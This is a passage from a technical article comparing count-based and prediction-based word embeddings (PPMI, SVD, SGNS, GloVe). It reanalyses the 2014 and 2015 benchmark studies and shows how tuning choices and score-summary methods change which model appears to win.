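| Prediction-based, best single setting | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Count-based, worst single setting | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Prediction-based, worst single setting | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Collobert and Weston's vectors | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.57 |

When each family uses its best setting for each task, prediction-based models beat count-based models in thirteen of the fourteen columns and tie in the other. When each family has to use one setting throughout, prediction-based models win eleven columns, lose two and tie one. Both losses are on small tests, one with 44 nouns to categorise and the other with 100 verb–noun pairs, where the difference is a single point.

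Baroni and colleagues ranked all 84 models together on each column and chose the single settings by mean rank. The best prediction-based model has a mean rank of 10, and the best count-based model has 35. The worst prediction-based model has a mean rank of 51, which only six of the 36 count-based models beat. The worst count-based model has a mean rank of 83, so it was close to last on nearly every column.

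They also tried what they call perhaps the most realistic scenario, in which an experimenter tunes on one small benchmark, here RG-65, and uses the best setting everywhere else. On the other thirteen columns, the prediction-based model chosen this way wins eleven and ties two. So the 2014 result does not depend on a lucky setting, at least among those they tried.

The result depends on which models represent each family. Collobert and Weston's vectors, which come from a prediction-based model trained for two months on Wikipedia, score below the best single count-based model on all fourteen columns. Baroni and colleagues point out that they would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had used these vectors to represent prediction, as two of the three earlier comparisons had done. They recommend prediction-based models with the caveat that "they are not all created equal".

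Baroni and colleagues acknowledged that settings they left out might have improved the count-based models somewhat, but they thought further work on prediction-based models was more promising. In 2015, another group tried some of those settings.

### The same information in both families

The retest grew out of a mathematical result about skip-gram with negative sampling (SGNS), the other main method in word2vec. For every word and context word that occur together in the text, SGNS draws *k* random context words. It then adjusts the vectors so that the dot product of word and context is high for the real pair and low for the random ones. In 2014 Levy and Goldberg proved that, if the vectors are long enough, the ideal result of this training is

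**w** · **c** = PMI(*w*, *c*) − log *k*

PMI stands for pointwise mutual information, a measure of association that count-based models had used for years:

PMI(*w*, *c*) = log ( #(*w*, *c*) · |*D*| / ( #(*w*) · #(*c*) ) )

Here #(*w*, *c*) is the number of times the two words occur together, #(*w*) and #(*c*) are the numbers of pairs that contain each word, and |*D*| is the number of pairs in the whole text. PMI is zero if the words occur together as often as they would by chance. Most count-based models use positive PMI (PPMI), which sets negative values to zero.

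SGNS therefore approximates the same table that a count-based model computes in full, but the match is exact only in theory. Fan (2026), in *A Statistical Inference Framework for PMI Estimation and SGNS Word Embeddings*, trained 100-dimensional vectors on a small corpus and found that the learned values rose by about 0.70 for each unit of PMI, where the theory predicts 1. *Deconstructing and reconstructing word embedding algorithms* (2019) also notes that compressing the PPMI table did not reproduce the results of SGNS. One reason is that standard compression weights errors in all cells equally, while SGNS gives more weight to pairs that occur often.

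Still, if the two families draw on nearly the same information, it is odd that one beats the other by eight to thirteen points on word pairs. In *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings*, Levy, Goldberg and Dagan (2015) suspected that the gap came from the many small design choices built into word2vec, which some of its papers mention only in passing or not at all. They treated all these choices as hyperparameters, settings chosen before training, and applied them to count-based models wherever they could.

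### Smoothing the context counts

PMI overrates rare words. Suppose a text has a million word–context pairs, in which 90 common context words occur in 10,000 pairs each and 10,000 rare ones occur in ten pairs each. A target word that appears in 1,000 pairs co-occurs 100 times with one of the common words and once with one of the rare words. With natural logarithms, its PMI is log 10, or 2.30, with the common word and log 100, or 4.61, with the rare word. The rare word's PMI is twice as high, although its single co-occurrence with the target may be due to chance.

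Word2vec reduces this problem through the way it draws its random contexts. It raises every context word's count to the power 0.75 before turning the counts into probabilities. Levy and colleagues put the same smoothed probabilities into PMI:

P(*c*) = #(*c*)^0.75 / Σ #(*c*′)^0.75

In the toy text, 10,000 becomes 1,000 and 10 becomes 5.62, so the denominator is 90 × 1,000 + 10,000 × 5.62, or about 146,200. The common word's probability falls from 1 to 0.68 per cent, which raises its PMI to 2.68. The rare word's probability nearly quadruples, from 0.001 to 0.0038 per cent, which lowers its PMI to 3.26. The rare word still has the higher PMI, but the gap shrinks from 2.30 to 0.58.

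### Shifting PMI

The formula for SGNS subtracts log *k* from PMI. A count-based model can do the same, setting whatever falls below zero to zero:

SPPMI(*w*, *c*) = max( PMI(*w*, *c*) − log *k*, 0 )

The table applies both refinements to the toy text.

| | Rare context | Common context |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings with the target word | 1 | 100 |
| PMI | 4.61 | 2.30 |
| Smoothed PMI | 3.26 | 2.68 |
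| Smoothed and shifted, *k* = 5 | 1.65 | 1.07 |
| Smoothed and shifted, *k* = 15 | 0.55 | 0 |

The shift removes weak associations, and a large shift also removes useful information. At *k* = 15 the target word loses the context it occurred with a hundred times and keeps the one it occurred with once. This fits Levy and colleagues' results with uncompressed PPMI vectors, where the best configuration used *k* = 5 on six of the eight tests and *k* = 15 on none.

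SGNS itself always did best with more than one random context (*k* > 1). Levy and colleagues explain that a larger *k* makes real pairs seem less probable, which is the shift, and also gives SGNS more random examples to learn from. Only the shift applies to a table of counts.

### Weighting the singular values

The usual way to compress the table is singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix *M* into three:

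*M* = *U* · Σ · *V*ᵀ

Each row of *U* belongs to a word, and each row of *V* to a context. Σ holds the singular values in decreasing order, and each value measures how much its dimension contributes to the table. Keeping only the first few hundred gives the closest approximation to the table with that many dimensions. The textbook word vectors are the rows of the shortened *U*Σ, because their dot products equal those between the rows of the approximated table.

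Levy and colleagues used the more general form *U*Σ^*p*, where *p* = 1 gives the textbook vectors, *p* = 0.5 splits the singular values evenly between words and contexts, and *p* = 0 drops them. The choice of *p* can change which words count as close. Suppose the table has two dimensions with singular values 100 and 4, and two words have the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) in *U*. With *p* = 1, the first dimension dominates and the cosine between the two words is 0.99. The cosine falls to 0.87 with *p* = 0.5 and to −0.28 with *p* = 0.

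Word2vec treats its word and context vectors alike, which suggested trying 0.5 and 0 for the exponent *p* on SVD's singular values, in place of the textbook value of 1. The textbook value performed worst. With a window of two words and all other refinements off, SVD vectors average 0.551 over six word-pair lists with *p* = 1, 0.611 with *p* = 0.5 and 0.612 with *p* = 0. With a window of ten, the *p* = 1 vectors trail the *p* = 0 vectors by ten points.

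Levy and colleagues say that theory does not make clear why the symmetric versions are better. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (Carrington, Bharath and Preston, 2019) shows why the compression itself cannot settle the matter. Any power of Σ removed from the word vectors can be moved to the context vectors without changing their product, so every value of *p* approximates the table equally well. The cosines do change, and the benchmark score changes with them. Carrington and colleagues also replaced the singular values with arbitrary numbers, some of them random, and these did about as well on WordSim-353. People choose the exponent by comparing the benchmark scores of equally good approximations, so the value they choose is weak evidence about meaning.

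### What each refinement is worth

Levy and colleagues compared the best model that uses a refinement with the best without it. The table gives the range of the differences, in points, across their six word-pair lists.

| Refinement | PPMI | SVD | SGNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed context counts | 0.0 to +3.5 | −0.3 to +1.1 | 0.0 to +1.4 |
| Shift (*k* above 1) | +0.6 to +4.9 | −4.6 to −1.7 | +0.5 to +2.9 |

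Smoothing is the only refinement they recommend applying everywhere. Their paper reports that it raises PPMI scores by an average of over three points per test, but that average includes a 9.2-point gain on one set of analogies. On the word-pair lists alone, the average gain is 2.1 points.

The shift helps PPMI and harms SVD on every list. Řehůřek, who developed a widely used word2vec program, reports an extreme case of the harm to SVD in his blog post *Making sense of word2vec*. On analogies, accuracy for compressed vectors dropped from 39.4 to 3.8 per cent when *k* rose from 1 to 10. He could not explain scores that low. Levy and colleagues suspect that the shift fills the table with so many zeros that SVD ends up approximating an all-zero table.

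Another refinement, adding each word's context vector to its word vector, can shift a model from measuring similarity towards measuring relatedness. Both word2vec and GloVe, a 2014 Stanford model that fits vectors to the logarithms of the counts, learn a second vector for each word in its role as a context. Adding the two vectors makes the cosine depend partly on whether two words appear near each other, and not only on whether they appear in similar contexts. For GloVe, this raises the score on the relatedness subset of WordSim-353 by 4.7 points and lowers the score on SimLex-999, which tests similarity, by 2.6. For SGNS, the changes are +2.2 and −2.3.

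### The 2015 retest

Levy and colleagues trained every model on the same 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 189,533 words. They compared uncompressed PPMI, SVD, SGNS and GloVe, using 500 dimensions for the last three. They trained each method with windows of 2, 5 or 10 words, with or without giving nearer words more weight, and with or without discarding some occurrences of frequent words. Combining these twelve variations with the other settings that apply to each method gave 72 PPMI models, 432 SVD models, 144 SGNS models and 24 GloVe models, 672 in all. They scored these on six word-pair lists and two sets of analogies.

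Their results come in four stages. In the plain stage, every refinement is off. The word2vec-style stage uses settings close to word2vec's defaults for all methods. The best-case stage uses whichever setting gives each method its highest score on the list in question. The cross-validated stage tunes each method on pairs other than those used to score it. For a window of two words, the table shows the leading method on each list and how many points it is ahead of the runner-up.

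| Benchmark | Plain | Word2vec-style | Best case | Cross-validated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim-353, similarity subset | SVD, 5.2 | SVD, 1.1 | SVD and SGNS tie | SGNS, 1.7 |
| WordSim-353, relatedness subset | SVD, 7.1 | PPMI, 1.6 | PPMI, 0.6 | PPMI, 2.4 |
| MEN | SVD, 6.4 | SVD, 3.2 | SVD, 0.4 | SVD, 0.4 |
| MTurk-287 | SGNS, 3.0 | PPMI, 1.0 | SGNS, 0.7 | SGNS, 0.7 |
| Rare Words | SVD, 7.2 | SVD, 8.3 | SVD, 4.4 | SVD, 5.1 |
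| SimLex-999 | SVD, 2.1 | SGNS, 2.1 | SGNS, 0.6 | SGNS, 0.8 |

With plain settings, SVD, a count-based method, scores highest on five of the six lists, so someone who turned off all the extra settings for fairness would have reported the reverse of the 2014 result. On SimLex-999, SVD leads SGNS by 0.422 to 0.401 with plain settings, but SGNS leads by the same margin, 0.423 to 0.402, with word2vec-style settings.

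Most of the leads also shrink as the tuning improves, except on Rare Words, where SVD stays well ahead throughout. Elsewhere, the settings matter more than the method. On the relatedness subset, PPMI scores 0.540 in the plain stage and 0.688 with word2vec-style settings. After cross-validation, PPMI, SVD and SGNS all score within 0.03 of one another on that subset.

Even the plain stage departs from the textbook setting for SVD. The paper's captions give *p* = 0, while a later passage gives the default as 0.5. The printed scores average 0.612, which fits *p* = 0. Either value avoids the lower scores that SVD gets with the textbook setting.

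### Why tuning on the test inflates scores

The best-case stage uses the same human ratings to choose the setting and to grade it. Any score on a few hundred pairs depends partly on chance, and the top-scoring setting tends to be one that benefited from chance on those pairs. Its score therefore overstates how well it would do on new pairs.

The more settings one tries, the more the best score overstates a method's performance. Suppose all settings are equally good and each score has an independent chance error with a standard deviation of one point. The best of 8 scores will be about 1.4 points too high on average, and the best of 144 about 2.6. With the window fixed at two words, GloVe had 8 settings in the 2015 study and SVD had 144. In practice, a method's settings are all tested on the same word pairs and their errors are largely shared, so SVD's advantage is smaller than these figures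 imply.

Carrington and colleagues show how much tuning can raise a benchmark score. They took published 300-dimensional word2vec vectors and automatically rescaled each dimension to improve the score on a benchmark. The score rose from 0.700 to 0.797 on WordSim-353 and from 0.441 to 0.583 on SimLex-999. The fourteen-point gain on SimLex-999 comes from fitting 300 numbers to the ratings of 999 pairs, though it would look like a breakthrough in a results table. They present the method only as a demonstration and say that serious use of it would require cross-validation.

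Two-fold cross-validation, which Levy and colleagues used, keeps the choosing and the grading apart:

1. Split the word pairs into two halves, A and B.
2. Score every setting on A, and keep the best one.
3. Score that setting on B.
4. Swap the halves, so that B chooses the setting and A grades it.
5. Average the two grades.

In cross-validation, no word pair is used both to choose a setting and to score it. With a two-word window, cross-validated scores average 0.9 points below best-case scores for GloVe and 1.2 points below for each of the other three methods. The size of this gap depends more on the length of the list than on the method. The four methods lose between 1.9 and 3.2 points on MTurk-287, but only 0.1 points each on MEN, which has 3,000 pairs. Best-case scores therefore deserve more suspicion on short lists than on long ones.

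Cross-validation doesn't remove every advantage of tuning. Both halves of SimLex-999 come from the same raters under the same instructions, so the chosen setting can still suit SimLex-999 better than other benchmarks. The scores in one row of the cross-validated table can also come from different sets of vectors. The SVD that scores 0.777 on MEN may have different settings from the SVD that scores 0.425 on SimLex-999, so someone who needs one set of vectors may not be able to get both scores.

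### What went wrong in 2014

Levy and colleagues attribute the 2014 result to an uneven comparison. The word2vec models used settings their designers had already tuned, including smoothing and the shift, while the count-based models used neither. The compressed count-based models also used the textbook exponent, *p* = 1.

The explanation does not fully fit the 2014 comparison. It concerns SGNS, but all the word2vec models in that comparison used CBOW, which Levy and colleagues say is hard to express as compressing a table. The missing shift cannot have hurt the compressed models, since the shift makes SVD worse. The exponent cannot explain why the best count-based model lost, because that model used uncompressed PPMI.

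Their own tables include CBOW with word2vec-style settings, which allows a more direct check. All scores below are for a window of two words.

| Benchmark | Plain PPMI | Plain SVD | CBOW, word2vec-style | PPMI, word2vec-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim-353, similarity subset | 0.709 | 0.776 | 0.766 | 0.755 |
| WordSim-353, relatedness subset | 0.540 | 0.658 | 0.613 | 0.688 |
| MEN | 0.688 | 0.752 | 0.757 | 0.745 |
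| MTurk-287 | 0.648 | 0.557 | 0.663 | 0.686 |
| Rare Words | 0.393 | 0.506 | 0.480 | 0.423 |
| SimLex-999 | 0.338 | 0.422 | 0.412 | 0.354 |

Comparing CBOW with plain PPMI nearly repeats the 2014 comparison. CBOW leads by six to seven points on the first three lists, which both studies used. In 2014, with one setting throughout, it led by eight to eleven. Once PPMI has the same refinements, CBOW's lead falls to about one point on the similarity subset and on MEN, and PPMI leads on the relatedness subset by 7.5 points. The diagnosis holds up well on these lists.

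On Rare Words and SimLex-999, which Baroni and colleagues did not use, refined PPMI still trails CBOW by almost six points. SVD closes that gap with the exponent as its only refinement. With the textbook exponent, SVD would average 0.551 over the six lists, almost the same as plain PPMI's 0.553. This may be why Baroni and colleagues found that compression did not help count-based models.

In their own results, the worst prediction-based model used a training procedure that draws no random contexts, so it had no smoothing or shift, and it did not discard frequent words. Without these refinements, it beat the best single count-based model on two of the five word-pair columns and lost on three, which is another hint that prediction alone gave no clear advantage.

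Levy and colleagues did not rerun the 2014 study. They used a different corpus, about half the size, and a smaller vocabulary, and they did not retrain the 2014 models with the missing settings. The refinements also left a gap on a set of analogies about grammar, such as *good* is to *best* as *smart* is to *smartest*. After cross-validation, SGNS answers 64 per cent of these correctly and PPMI 54 per cent, under the scoring method that favours PPMI.

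### The 1.7 points

Levy and colleagues support their verdict by comparing SGNS with SVD in the cross-validated table. They say that SGNS has the lower average on the word-pair lists with windows of two and five words, and that it never beats SVD by more than 1.7 points on any list. The table below gives the SGNS score minus the SVD score, in points.

| Benchmark | Window 2 | Window 5 | Window 10 |
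|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim-353, similarity subset | +1.7 | +0.8 | +2.8 |
| WordSim-353, relatedness subset | +0.4 | +1.1 | +1.9 |
| MEN | −0.4 | −0.4 | +0.5 |
| MTurk-287 | +1.4 | +2.4 | +5.0 |
| Rare Words | −5.9 | −4.5 | −3.1 |
| SimLex-999 | +0.8 | −1.3 | +0.3 |

The statement about averages is right, although the difference is only about 0.3 points at both windows. The figure of 1.7 is right for a window of two, but at a window of five SGNS leads by 2.4 points on MTurk-287 (0.663 against 0.639). This error barely affects the argument, because SVD leads by more than that on Rare Words, and MTurk-287 is so short that the 2.4-point gap may well be chance.

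The results for the window of ten matter more. SGNS leads there on five of the six lists, by up to five points, and has the higher average. Levy and colleagues' claim isn't wrong, since it covers only the two narrower windows, but a reader could easily miss that restriction. Count-based models did best with narrow windows, and the 2014 study also used only windows of two and five.

### The verdict on GloVe

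The 2014 paper that introduced GloVe reported that GloVe beat SGNS. Levy and colleagues found that SGNS beat GloVe on every test once each method could use its best window, and they give three reasons for the difference. They let SGNS add context vectors, which GloVe's designers had proposed for GloVe. They also used a second set of analogies that the GloVe paper had left out, and trained all the methods on the same text.

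SGNS beats GloVe on all six word-pair lists at every window size. The results on Google's analogies are closer. At a window of ten, GloVe leads by 0.8 points under one scoring method and by 0.2 under the other. Řehůřek trained both models on the same 1.9 billion words of Wikipedia and also found them nearly level on analogies, with 68.3 per cent for word2vec and 67.1 for GloVe.

One of GloVe's scores on the Google analogies must be wrong or come from a different search. With a two-word window, GloVe gets 56.9 per cent in the best-case table and 64.9 in the cross-validated table, which is impossible if both tables cover the same settings. The setting that does best on half A of the test is at least as accurate there as the setting chosen on half B, and its accuracy on B is the one used in cross-validation. Its accuracy on the whole test is therefore at least as high as the cross-validated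 figure. (This need not hold for correlations, because the correlations on two halves may not average to the correlation on the whole list. PPMI's cross-validated score on the relatedness subset is 0.2 points higher than its best-case score.) The discrepancy doesn't affect the word-pair lists, but it makes the best-case table a poor guide to GloVe's analogy scores.

GloVe also had the least room to improve through tuning. Smoothing and the shift do not apply to it, because it learns its own correction for each word's frequency. Levy and colleagues kept its default rule for weighting frequent pairs, although they note that one could tune that too.

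### How far the conclusion reaches

Levy and colleagues note in a footnote that their conclusions rely on the specific data and settings of their experiments, and that others might lead to different conclusions. They also trained SGNS and GloVe on 10.5 billion words, seven times as much text, with a window of ten and 16 settings, but the count-based methods needed too much memory to be included. The finding that neither family has a consistent advantage therefore applies to a corpus of 1.5 billion words, and it leaves open whether count-based models would perform as well as the others on a larger one.

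More text did not always help SGNS. With the larger corpus and the same window, its scores fell by one to three points on both subsets of WordSim-353 and on SimLex-999. They rose by about one point on MEN and MTurk-287, and from 0.281 to 0.451 on Rare Words. The Rare Words gain is large only because all four methods had dropped by 15 to 21 points on that benchmark when the window on the smaller corpus widened from five to ten. The paper doesn't explain that drop. Because it affects every method and doesn't appear with the larger corpus at the same window, it probably reflects something about that run rather than wide windows in general.

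*Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (Qi, Bagheri and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways of weighting a table of counts on three corpora and shows that the ranking also changes with the text. On WordSim-353, a weighting based on the square roots of the counts beats PPMI by five points on a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia and by three on the British National Corpus, but PPMI wins by two points on a full copy of Wikipedia from 2024. Setting negative PMI values to zero adds two points on the small Wikipedia sample and 38 on the full copy.

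Qi and colleagues conclude that two new count-based methods do slightly better overall than the standard methods, which include SGNS and GloVe. But their setup favored the count-based methods, unlike the 2014 comparison, which favored prediction-based models. The count-based methods could use anything from 2 to 10,000 dimensions and two different exponents, while SGNS and GloVe used between 200 and 600 dimensions and default settings for everything else except the window.

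In his talk *word embeddings what, how and whither*, Goldberg, a co-author of the retest, concludes from such results that what goes into a model, especially the choice of contexts, matters much more than the algorithm. To people whose algorithm does well on many word-similarity datasets, he replies that the datasets are not diverse enough and should have been a single dataset.

Levy and colleagues recommend that people who simply need vectors tune all the settings for their task. If that is impractical, they suggest SGNS with many negative samples. They argue that SGNS has no general advantage in accuracy, but it never does much worse than the other methods in their tests, trains fastest, and needs by far the least memory and disk space.

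## How the choice of summary changes the winner

Levy and colleagues compared SVD with SGNS partly by their average scores on six word-pair lists. SVD has the higher average with a window of two or five words, but SGNS ranks higher under other common summaries of the same scores.

### Five summaries of one table

These are their cross-validated scores for a window of two words, with the number of pairs in each list.

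| Benchmark | Pairs | PPMI | SVD | SGNS | GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim-353, similarity subset | 203 | 0.732 | 0.772 | 0.789 | 0.720 |
| WordSim-353, relatedness subset | 252 | 0.699 | 0.671 | 0.675 | 0.605 |
| MEN | 3,000 | 0.744 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.728 |
| MTurk-287 | 287 | 0.654 | 0.647 | 0.661 | 0.606 |
| Rare Words | 2,034 | 0.457 | 0.508 | 0.449 | 0.389 |
| SimLex-999 | 999 | 0.382 | 0.425 | 0.433 | 0.388 |

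SVD has the higher average score, since its scores add up to 3.800 and SGNS's to 3.780. SGNS has the highest score on more lists, three to SVD's two. SGNS also has the better mean rank. On the six lists in order, it ranks 1, 2, 2, 1, 3 and 1, which gives a mean of 10/6, or 1.67. SVD ranks 2, 3, 1, 3, 1 and 2, which gives 2.00. The next table has the full results, with the best in each row in bold.

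| Summary | PPMI | SVD | SGNS | GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.611 | **0.633** | 0.630 | 0.573 |
| Win count | 1 | 2 | **3** | 0 |
| Mean rank | 2.50 | 2.00 | **1.67** | 3.83 |
| Pair-weighted mean | 0.599 | **0.635** | 0.618 | 0.566 |
| Median | **0.677** | 0.659 | 0.668 | 0.606 |

Three of the four methods come first on at least one summary. PPMI has the highest median but is third on every other summary. The median of six scores depends only on the middle two, where PPMI does well, so how low it scores on SimLex-999 and Rare Words doesn't affect its median.

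The pattern changes again with wider windows. The table below compares SVD and SGNS only and gives the leader's figure first.

| Summary | Window 2 | Window 5 | Window 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | SVD, 0.633 to 0.630 | SVD, 0.629 to 0.626 | SGNS, 0.608 to 0.596 |
| Win count | SGNS, 3 to 2 | SVD, 3 to 1 | SGNS, 4 to 1 |
| Mean rank | SGNS, 1.67 to 2.00 | tie at 1.83 | SGNS, 1.33 to 2.17 |
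| Pair-weighted mean | SVD, 0.635 to 0.618 | SVD, 0.630 to 0.614 | SVD, 0.571 to 0.568 |

At a window of five, SGNS wins on only one list but ties with SVD on mean rank, because it comes second on the other five. At a window of ten, SGNS leads on every summary except the pair-weighted mean.

### How one list decides the average

With a window of two, SVD leads SGNS by 5.9 points on Rare Words, which is more than SGNS's leads on four other lists combined (4.3 points). SVD therefore has the higher average when Rare Words is included, but without it SGNS leads by 0.666 to 0.658. SGNS also leads without Rare Words at the wider windows, by 0.660 to 0.655 and by 0.674 to 0.653.

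The six lists can be combined into 20 different sets of three. With a window of two, SVD has the highest average in the ten sets that include Rare Words, and SGNS has the highest in the other ten.

Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, did the same exercise on a larger scale with SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tasks. They averaged the scores of about 55 models over every subset of the tasks. Across the 70 subsets of four tasks, six different models ranked first, and there were almost 60 different orderings of the top three. The paper calls this "task selection bias".

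Rare Words matters so much because the four methods' scores differ more there than on any other list. The best and worst scores are 11.9 points apart on Rare Words but only 4.9 on MEN. A list on which all methods score nearly the same adds almost nothing to the differences between their averages, however important the list may be.

A plain average gives a point on one list the same weight as a point on any other. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, doubts that scores from different data sets can be compared in this way. He also notes that one very good result can make up for poor results elsewhere, and one total failure can outweigh fair results on everything else. He reviewed five years of papers from a leading machine-learning conference and found that at most a tenth of the relevant ones reported such averages in any year. He took this as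 a sign that the field found them meaningless, but word-embedding researchers use them freely.

Demšar allows an exception for related problems, such as diagnosing one disease from several hospitals' records. Word-pair lists may not qualify. They all share the task of ordering pairs and are scored by a correlation, but they differ in what people rated, how well raters agreed and how common the words are, so an extra point on Rare Words may be easier or harder to gain than one on MEN.

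Dehghani and colleagues mention the geometric mean as an alternative, because plain averages give extra weight to tasks with more room for improvement. The geometric mean multiplies the six scores and takes the sixth root, so equal percentage gains count equally. With a window of two, using it increases SVD's lead over SGNS from 0.3 points to 0.6 (0.619 against 0.613). SGNS scores 12 per cent lower than SVD on Rare Words, and a shortfall of a given size lowers the geometric mean more on a low-scoring list.

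The pair-weighted mean is better justified because one misplaced pair distorts a long list's score less than a short one's. But it gives MEN 44 per cent of the weight and Rare Words 30 per cent, and with a window of two, SVD leads on both. The two WordSim-353 subsets together get less than 7 per cent. A list's length reflects how many ratings its makers collected, which has little to do with how much each kind of word matters to someone using the vectors.

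The exact weights are also uncertain. Levy and colleagues left out words that appeared fewer than 100 times in their text, so some Rare Words pairs probably had no vectors. If the evaluation skipped those pairs and fewer than about 1,380 of the 2,034 remained, SGNS would overtake SVD on the pair-weighted mean with a window of ten. With a window of two, SVD would still lead even if only 80 remained.

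### Wins and ranks depend on the other models

A win count ignores the size of each win. With a window of ten, PPMI beats SGNS on the relatedness subset by 0.701 to 0.700 and gets the same credit as SVD for its 3.1-point win on Rare Words. Some authors count only the differences that pass a statistical test, but Demšar argues that this makes the count less reliable. An algorithm that was slightly ahead on a thousand independent data sets would get no credit if each gap failed the test.

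Win counts also depend on which other models are in the table. With a window of five, SVD has three wins, PPMI two and SGNS one. SGNS is second on both lists that PPMI wins, so without PPMI it would tie with SVD at three wins each.

Mean rank uses every position, not just first place, but adding a third model can still reverse the order of two others. In this invented example, model A beats model B on three of five lists.

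| List | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Mean rank, A and B only | 1.4 | 1.6 | – |
| Mean rank, all three | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

C scores below B on every list but above A on the last two, so adding C moves A from second place to third on those two lists and leaves B's ranks unchanged. B now has the better mean rank, although A's and B's scores are the same as before.

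Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, warn that the choice of algorithms to compare can distort mean ranks in ordinary research. Suppose a researcher enters a new algorithm, three weaker versions of it and an older rival. The new algorithm and the rival each win on half the data sets. Where the rival wins, the new algorithm comes second. Where the new algorithm wins, its weaker versions also beat the rival, which comes fifth. The new algorithm's mean rank is 1.5 and the rival's is 3, although they tie head to head. Papers on word embeddings often include several versions of the authors' own model, so their mean ranks can be distorted in the same way.

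Benavoli and colleagues found the same effect in real results from seven classifiers on 54 data sets. They ranked the classifiers in groups of four. The gap in mean rank between hidden naive Bayes and naive Bayes was 0.76 in one group. It fell to 0.61 when a different classifier replaced one of the other two, which was enough to change whether the difference was significant under a standard test. They recommend testing each pair of algorithms using only that pair's results.

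### Counting the same pairs more than once

In *Encoding Prior Knowledge with Eigenword Embeddings*, Osborne, Narayan and Cohen (2015) took the plain average over eleven word-pair lists. They argue that each list represents a different aspect of word similarity, so the average indicates the overall quality of the vectors.

The eleven lists are less varied than this suggests. Three are WordSim-353 and its two subsets. Osborne and colleagues say the subsets were re-annotated, but both use the original ratings. Two more are RG-65 and MC-30, which overlap with each other and with WordSim-353. These five lists make up 45 per cent of the average but contain at most 388 different pairs, about 7 per cent of the total.

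The average also hides large differences between the models on individual benchmarks. Without added dictionary knowledge, skip-gram averages 64.1 (correlation times 100), GloVe 59.7 and eigenwords 59.5. Eigenwords are the count-based vectors that the paper sets out to improve. On WordSim-353, the best-known list, they score 69.6 and skip-gram scores 58.3. GloVe and eigenwords are almost tied on average, but eigenwords lead by at least 11 points on WordSim-353 and GloVe leads by 7 on RG-65.

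Dehghani and colleagues describe a similar problem in a collection of image tasks, where two tasks use the same pictures, which gives those pictures extra weight. One remedy is to average related tasks first, then average the groups. In the table from Levy and colleagues, the two overlapping WordSim-353 subsets make up a third of the plain average. With a window of two, treating them as one list increases SVD's lead over SGNS from 0.3 to 0.6 points, because SGNS beats SVD on both subsets. PPMI also loses its only win, since SGNS has the highest combined score on the two subsets.

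Some tables also mix two kinds of correlation. Baroni and colleagues, for example, used Pearson's only for RG-65. Pearson's correlation measures how close the scores come to a straight-line relationship, so it depends on the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order. The invented model with a Spearman correlation of 0.70 on five WordSim-353 pairs has a Pearson correlation of 0.89 on the same pairs. Win counts and mean ranks still work with such a mixture if every model in a column is scored the same way, but an average combines numbers that measure different things.

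### Summaries used to choose settings

Researchers also use summaries to choose a model's settings. The two rules mentioned earlier, picking the settings with the best average or those that beat a baseline most often, come from *Deep Multilingual Correlation for Improved Word Embeddings* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2015), a paper on improving word vectors by combining information from two languages. Faruqui and colleagues present both rules as ways to avoid fitting a model to a single list.

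The rules can disagree, and the second, which only counts wins over a baseline, depends on the baseline chosen. Suppose SVD and SGNS were two settings of one model, scored with a window of two. The first rule would choose SVD. The second would tie them with GloVe as the baseline, because GloVe is weak enough that both beat it on all six lists. It would also tie them with PPMI as the baseline, because each beats PPMI on four lists.

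### Treating benchmarks as voters

Several researchers have used social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. They treat each benchmark as a voter who ranks the models. In *What are the best systems?*, Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022) recommend the Kemeny consensus, the overall order that contradicts the fewest of the voters' head-to-head preferences.

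With a window of two, SGNS beats SVD on four of the six lists and PPMI on four, and SVD beats PPMI on four. All three beat GloVe on every list, except that PPMI loses to GloVe on SimLex-999. The Kemeny order is SGNS, SVD, PPMI, GloVe, because it contradicts 7 of the 36 head-to-head results and no other order contradicts fewer. With a window of five, SGNS and SVD each beat the other on three lists, so the Kemeny method cannot rank one above the other. In the invented example with A, B and C, the Kemeny order keeps A ahead of B.

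Finding the Kemeny order can take too long with many models, so Colombo and colleagues use the Borda count instead. The Borda count adds up each model's ranks, so it gives the same order as the mean rank, and adding a third model can likewise change the order of two others.

One study re-ranked the published results for three collections of language tasks. In all three, the system with the highest average stayed first. On XTREME, which tests models in many languages, the system with the third-highest average dropped to sixth. Its average was only 1.2 points above the sixth-highest.

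Colombo and colleagues also found that rank-based orders changed less than average-based ones when they removed some of the tasks. They compared each method with its own ranking on the full set of tasks, so this shows that rank-based orders are more stable, not that they are more accurate. In a simulation, multiplying one task's scores by a constant badly distorted the averages but left the ranks unchanged. The danger is smaller for word-pair lists because correlations cannot exceed 1, though the wide spread of scores on Rare Words has a similar but milder effect.

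Peyrard, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Better than Average*, propose the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength λ based on how often it beats the others:

P(A beats B) = λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B)

With only two systems, each system's strength is its number of wins. If each list counts as one contest, SGNS has a 4/(4 + 2), or 67 per cent, chance of beating SVD with a window of two. Peyrard and colleagues apply the model to individual test items, such as documents to summarise. That is not possible within a word-pair list, because Spearman's ρ gives a single score for the whole list.

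"Better than Average" (Peyrard et al., 2021) re-evaluates 296 sets of results from summarisation, translation, image captioning and dialogue. The average and the median picked different best systems in 18 per cent of them, and the average and the Bradley–Terry model in 40 per cent. The abstract gives a single figure of about 30 per cent. Each comparison used the same system outputs and changed only the method of combining the scores.

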